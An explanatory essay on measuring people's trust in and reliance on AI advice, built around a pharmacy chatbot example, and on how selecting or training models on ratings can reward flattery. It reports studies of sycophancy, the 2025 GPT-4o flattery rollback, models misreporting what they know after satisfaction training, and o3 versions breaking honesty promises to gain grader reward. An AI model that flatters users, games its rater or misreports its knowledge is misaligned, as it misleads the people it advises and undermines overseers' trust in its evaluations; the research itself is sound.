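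However, a single decision is a noisy sample of how someone usually behaves, and noise weakens correlations. Suppose one decision measures a person's tendency to follow advice with a reliability of 0.3. If each person had made ten such decisions, the correlation would have been nearly 0.6 instead of 0.35. These figures may therefore understate how much trust matters to people's habits, but the pharmacy still couldn't use a rating to predict whether a particular customer will take two particular pills tonight.

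### Why people rely on systems they don't trust

Some people use a system they distrust because asking a person would be embarrassing. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but said they relied on AI more because they could ask it privately, without bothering anyone or looking incompetent. One also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

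Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their evidence is thin because they interviewed only eight people and relied on what the students said about their habits instead of observing them. They also compared two sources of help, a teaching assistant and a chatbot. Students may choose the chatbot for convenience despite trusting it less, but those who trust it more may still use it more than their classmates do. The pattern is still plausible. A man with a heart condition who wants to know whether he can take Viagra may trust a pharmacist more but ask a chatbot because he can do so without other customers in line behind him.

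Workload can have a similar effect. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study were more likely to follow the automation's prompts when they reported a heavier mental workload. Patton suggests that people with too much to do are almost forced to depend on automation, whatever they think of it. However, Patton found only a few experiments that varied workload, and their results were inconsistent for both trust and use.

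People may check a system they trust when the stakes are high. A customer may think a pharmacy's chatbot is equally good on cough sweets and blood thinners, but ring the pharmacist only about the blood thinner. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, describes people as weighing the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do. For example, people are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive.

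People also follow advice they distrust when they have little confidence in their own answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so it could be right in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

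Participants rated one assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet they adopted its answer to the final question 61% of the time. In the first two experiments, the final question was the one participants had felt least sure about. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among participants in the third experiment who had been told the right answer each time, only 21% adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation. The experiments differed in other ways too, but within each, people who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade. This agrees with Lee and Moray's findings on operators' trust and self-confidence.

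### Measuring whether people rely on the right answers

Following a system is only good when the system is right, so the pharmacy also needs to know which answers people follow. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies that measured this. In 20 of them, people first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice, and then could change their mind. This procedure allows several measures:

- Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's.
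- Switching is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's advice.
- Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice.
- Under-reliance means rejecting right advice.
- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

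Agreement and switching don't depend on who is right, so they can't show whether reliance is appropriate.

Suppose Ana, a trainee pharmacist, judges whether each of 100 pairs of medicines is safe or dangerous, with help from a test version of the chatbot:

| Ana's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Pairs | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 24 |
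| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm on 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.40. She accepts most of the chatbot's good corrections, but also switches from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one in nine cases out of 15. She ends up with 80 right answers, which is more than the 65 she started with but no more than the chatbot got on its own.

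Suppose three other trainees, Ben, Cara and Dan, start with the same answers as Ana, and all four rate their trust in the chatbot at 5 out of 7.

| Trainee | Switches to right advice (of 30) | Switches to wrong advice (of 15) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Ben | 22 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 76 |
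| Cara | 30 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 92 |
| Dan | 30 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 |

Ana, Ben and Cara each switch 33 times, so even a trust score that predicted switching perfectly would be the same for all three. Yet Cara gets 16 more answers right than Ben. Ben switches equally often whether the chatbot is right or wrong, and the two figures for anyone who does that add up to 1. Ana's add up to 1.2 and Cara's to 1.8, so Ana has some ability to tell good advice from bad and Cara has more.

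Dan accepts everything and gets as many right answers as Ana, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies reported. Dan also does better than Ben, even though Dan's relative self-reliance is zero. When someone can't tell good advice from bad and the system is right in most disagreements, always accepting its advice is the best policy. Low self-reliance is therefore a sign of danger, but it doesn't prove that the person is being unreasonable.

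The third experiment by Jones and colleagues provides a real example. Participants had answered the final question correctly before the assistant argued for the wrong answer, so the share who kept their answer is the group's relative self-reliance. Among people who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, that share was 79% if the assistant had always been wrong in those conversations and 33% if it had always been right. The second group had good reason to trust the assistant, and that trust made them more likely to accept its mistake.

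### How many cases the measures need

Relative self-reliance is hard to estimate for a good system because it is measured only on cases where the system is wrong. Ana's 0.40 comes from 15 cases and is compatible with a true figure from about 0.20 to 0.64. If the chatbot were wrong on only 5% of pairs, and Ana were still right at first on three-quarters of those, she would have to judge 400 pairs to produce 15 such cases. Researchers can add errors to save time, but participants may then become warier than they would be of the real system.

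These measures also count every mistake equally. If the chatbot calls a dangerous pair safe and Ana gives in, a patient could die. If it calls a safe pair dangerous, the patient may go without a useful medicine or take a worse one. The pharmacy should report the two kinds of error separately.

Asking people to answer first can change their behaviour too. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's may have the same effect. The pharmacy's customers usually ask the chatbot before forming a view, so a test like Ana's could make them look more careful than they are.

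### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views among the 22 studies: traditional (ten studies), appropriateness (ten) and dominance (two). The table shows how each view classifies the main outcomes. It leaves out the unusual cases in which someone changes an answer that the AI has just confirmed.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
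|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
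| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional measure compares only the advice with the final answer. By this count, Ana over-relied on 14 of the 20 wrong answers, or 70%. But in five of those cases she had made the same mistake before seeing any advice.

The appropriateness view excludes those five cases and gives a score of nine out of 15, or 60%. It better isolates how people respond when the AI contradicts them, but it excludes 55 of Ana's 100 cases. Some of these could matter in practice. For example, a customer who wrongly believed that two medicines were safe together might have rung the pharmacist if the chatbot hadn't agreed.

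The dominance view is about whether the technology's influence helps or harms the person's decisions. It includes cases of agreement, but its labels are confusing. When Ana corrects her own mistake by following the chatbot's advice, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but beneficial over-reliance in the dominance view. A company's announcement that it has "reduced over-reliance" therefore means little unless the company defines the term. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of cases for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate the measure they prefer.

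### Why behaviour can't replace ratings

Although ratings predict behaviour poorly, counting only what people do would not tell the pharmacy how much they trust the system. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) argues that researchers can attribute an action to trust only after analysing the whole situation, and that otherwise their measure "may just measure reliance". Patton objects to the common practice of using behaviour as a stand-in for trust for the same reason. The correlation between trust ratings and use is about 0.15, so a record of use is also a poor guide to a person's trust.

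Ana may switch because she trusts the chatbot too much, doubts herself or wants to go home. Her switches don't show which, and the same is true of the customer who followed bad advice at midnight.

Ratings can reveal differences in how people judge AI assistants that don't show in what people do. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some participants never learned which answers were right. They gave in to a wrong argument about equally often whether the assistant had always been right before (38%) or always wrong (48%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rated the two assistants differently for persuasiveness and deceptiveness.

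Patton suggests that how often people look at the automation to check on it may be the best behavioural measure of trust. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from only two studies, with 35 and six people, so the idea is promising but doesn't have much support yet.

Behavioural studies also have many of the weaknesses that critics find in surveys. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices (lay people or online workers), and many of the tasks had little to do with what they knew. An online worker who accepts a wrong answer about a stranger's loan application loses nothing, so accepting it is weak evidence of trust and a poor guide to what a customer will do with real pills.

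Seven of the studies used simulated AI, so the researchers wrote or selected the advice. This let them control the number and type of errors, which is useful for comparing groups. But the errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system, and figures such as Ana's 0.40 depend heavily on how easy the errors are to spot.

Most of the measures also count each answer as right or wrong and each person as accepting or rejecting it. But a chatbot's reply about blood thinners may contain four correct warnings and one wrong dose, and someone may follow half of it and look up the rest. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their measure missed people who would check the advice elsewhere, delay acting or follow only part of it.

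### What records of real use show

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of low stakes because the users have their own reasons for asking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses such records to study how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, but notes that they show what people say next and reveal little about what they believe or later decide. Someone asking about medication may type "are you sure?" and take the pills anyway, or type "thanks" and then ring the pharmacist. Many other users close the window without replying.

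Logs from AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, can come closer to recording a decision. Suppose the pharmacy uses an agent to prepare stock orders, and a staff member must approve each one. If someone approves a two-page order within a second, they can't have read it. A slower approval doesn't prove that they read it, because they may have been serving a customer. Approving an order unread may also be sensible if it is small and easy to cancel.

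The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether staff rely on the agent appropriately. If they approve 98% of all orders, the pharmacy still has to find out which orders were faulty. If staff approve 98% of the sound orders and 97% of the faulty ones, their approval is hardly a check. If they approve only 20% of the faulty ones, their approval is a useful safeguard. The overall rate could still be close to 98% in that case if faulty orders are rare.

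The pharmacy could study its customers in a similar way, if they agree. It would ask for a trust rating before each conversation, have pharmacists check the chatbot's answers soon afterwards, and use sales records to see what the customer bought. Suppose the pharmacists find 40 conversations in which the chatbot missed a dangerous combination, and 30 of those customers bought both medicines. The pharmacy would have to warn all 40 immediately, even if that disrupted the study. It could then compare the earlier ratings of the 30 who bought both medicines with those of the ten who didn't. It would still need to ask the 30 what they did with the medicines, since some may have bought one for themselves and the other for someone else.

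## What happens when systems are trained or selected on trust ratings

The pharmacy might also use ratings to choose which version of its chatbot to release, or train the chatbot to earn higher ratings. The ratings would then help shape the chatbot as well as measure it, so past evidence that they track its quality may no longer apply.

### Picking the best-rated version

A rating depends partly on how good the chatbot is and partly on whatever else pleases the customer. Suppose the pharmacy tries out four versions. Customers learn of some of the dangerous combinations a version misses, so versions that catch more get higher ratings. A version that catches 90 out of 100 starts with an average rating of 4, and each additional one it catches adds 0.1. An agreeable tone also raises the rating.

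| Version | Caught, out of 100 | Added by accuracy | Added by tone | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| B | 95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| C | 92 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| D | 90 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The first three versions have the same manner, and the more accurate ones get higher ratings. If the pharmacy had tested only those three, it would have had good evidence that ratings follow accuracy. But version D, which tends to tell customers they are probably right, gets the highest rating and misses ten times as many dangerous combinations as version A.

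*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible outputs of one model. Among the outputs the model usually produces, higher scores go with higher quality. But the top-scoring output, which appears only 2% of the time, is the worst of the three. Always choosing it lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

This can happen without anyone intending it. To raise version B's rating by 0.4 through accuracy, the engineers would have to make it catch four more of every 100 dangerous combinations, which might take a better database and months of checking. Adding a few reassuring phrases could raise the rating as much in an afternoon.

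Selecting on an imperfect rating can still improve accuracy. Suppose accuracy and tone vary independently across ten versions of a system, both following a bell curve, and ratings respond three times as strongly to tone as to accuracy. On average, the top-rated version will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean in tone and 0.5 better in accuracy.

The result changes if the more agreeable versions tend to be less accurate. With the same numbers, the best-rated version is on average less accurate than one picked at random once the correlation between tone and accuracy falls below −1/3. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that further selection stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, but can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common.

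### Whether warmth costs accuracy

There is now experimental evidence that giving a model a more pleasing manner can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

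The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

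Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A pharmacy that checked only such tests could easily miss the damage.

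The rewriting added validating language as well as friendliness, so the models may have learned to agree with people partly because the examples sounded like agreement. The models are also old now, and nobody selected them on ratings. The study therefore shows warmth can reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy a company's models would lose if it trained or selected them on ratings. The loss may be avoidable, since a good pharmacist can contradict a customer kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, but leave open whether that would work.

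### Whether people trust flattery more

Ratings push a system towards flattery only if flattery raises them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate people too much. Their 2025 preprint had reported two of the three.

In one study, eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The news site The Decoder quotes a case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

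In two of the experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

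The researchers measured trust with ten items from the MDMT, scored from 0 to 7. Four were about performance, such as "capable" and "dependable", and six about morality, such as "truthful" and "has integrity". The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were after a flattering reply. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply.

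| Measure | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, AI or human label | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust (0 to 7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Quality of the reply (1 to 7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

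Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

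The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the trust gap could mean that people reward flattery, punish criticism, or both. In the live chat, the critical model deserved no more trust than the favourable one. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so a model instructed to condemn the user must sometimes have been unfair. Both models' verdicts were fixed before the user described the conflict, so neither was informative, yet people trusted the favourable model more. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people trust worse advice, if one accepts the forum's verdict as the standard.

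The differences in trust are modest, around half a point, but someone who selects on ratings picks the version with the higher average however small the gap. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a company would need fewer than 200 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in performance trust found in the live chat.

### Training on people's judgements

Developers have long used people's judgements both to train language models and to choose between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Mrinank Sharma and others found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful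 the answers were.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes an AI system more agreeable. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average value of e^(βr) is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it.

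Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that ibuprofen is surely fine with her blood thinner. This is false, but the chatbot initially agrees in 20% of its replies. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections, training at strength 1 raises that share to 40%, and training at strength 3 raises it to 83%. If corrections score one point higher, training at strength 1 lowers the share from 20% to 8%. If the chatbot never agrees before training, the share stays at zero.

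Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Selecting answers by score can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

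Training for user satisfaction can also weaken the link between the information a model has and what it tells people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave a model positive, negative or no information and recorded what it then claimed. After such training, the association between the information and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs separately with multiple-choice questions and found that it could still identify the facts but was less likely to report them accurately.

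Raters don't always favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to label how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
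|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. These findings weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from those cases that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong. They didn't train any models on the data, so they can't say how often this happens.

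The pharmacy should worry about the 23.4-point figure because its customers, like the website's visitors, rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such people favour agreement more, since they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The Chatbot Arena result fits that conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

A more capable model might learn what its raters want and act on that knowledge. The evidence so far is about automated graders, so it applies to human raters only by analogy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise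 of honesty 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If models treated human raters the same way, high ratings would be weak evidence about how the models behave when nobody is rating them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

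The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks record satisfaction rather than trust, but training on them carries the same risk. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It didn't publish a test with the clicks removed, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

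The decision to release the model is clearer evidence about ratings. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery. The company sided with the users and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

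Good results in a user test support the claim that people like the new version and may use it more, but they don't show that the advice improved, because people who like being agreed with produce the same results. A fall in ratings is often more informative because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The pharmacy could therefore investigate when trust drops after an update, without treating a rise as a reason to release the update.

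### Public surveys and self-assessment

Surveys of public trust in health care AI can show whether people would accept the technology and which groups are worried. A government might also cite a survey in which most citizens trust such AI as evidence that it is trustworthy, but respondents are usually rating AI in general, while hospitals install specific systems. If 70% of people trust medical AI, that figure is the same whether a particular hospital's system is excellent or dangerous.

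Surveys become even less informative if officials adopt public trust as a target. An advertising campaign may raise measured trust faster than an inspectorate would, and the survey can't show which caused the rise. A better target would be the share of systems that pass an independent test, and surveys could then show whether the public has noticed changes in that share.

Some certificates might rest on a company's ratings of its own system. Suppose 80 companies rate themselves from 2 to 5 for safety and need a 4 to pass, and 20 companies deserve each score. Half the companies at each level rate themselves accurately, and the other half add a point, up to the maximum of 5. Twenty accurate raters pass, along with 30 generous ones, ten of which deserve only a 3. Ten of the 50 certified companies therefore fall short of the standard, and all ten are generous raters.

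Self-assessment is still useful because it can make a company consider questions it would otherwise have skipped, and it produces a written statement that others can check. The company should have to back up any certificate with evidence, such as its error rate and the test questions, and an outsider should repeat some of the tests. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before release. The audits would include how often a model endorses what users have done, which an auditor can measure without asking whether anyone trusts the model.

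### Training on ratings without rewarding flattery

Developers need not stop using human judgements. On most of the questions in Shapira and colleagues' test, the scores favoured correction, and selection made the model more honest. Developers need to design the ratings so that this happens more often.

It helps if raters can check the answers. A pharmacist with an interaction database can mark down the reply about ibuprofen for being wrong, however kindly the chatbot put it, but raters can't penalize errors they don't detect. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write instructions for AI judges that promoted values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with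 20 of these instruction sets, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions promoted the opposite values.

Developers can also combine ratings with independent tests. But if the pharmacy adds the trust rating to an accuracy score, a version that misses dangerous combinations can make up for it by being charming enough. The pharmacy would do better to set a minimum accuracy score first. In the example with four versions, requiring the chatbot to catch at least 95 of every 100 dangerous combinations eliminates C and D, and the pharmacy can then safely choose A, the better-rated of the other two.

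Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the ibuprofen example, a penalty of one point cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the share of agreeing replies stays at 20%. The penalty stops training from increasing flattery but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires reliably detecting that the customer is wrong and that the chatbot has agreed, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

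Finally, the pharmacy can keep its trust questionnaire out of training. It would train the chatbot on answers that pharmacists have checked, then ask customers how much they trust it. Because nobody has adjusted the chatbot to score well on the questionnaire, the ratings are better evidence of what customers think of a chatbot built for accuracy. But if the pharmacy makes 20 versions this way and releases the one customers trust most, it is selecting on trust again. To avoid that, it has to choose a version on other grounds before it looks at the trust scores.
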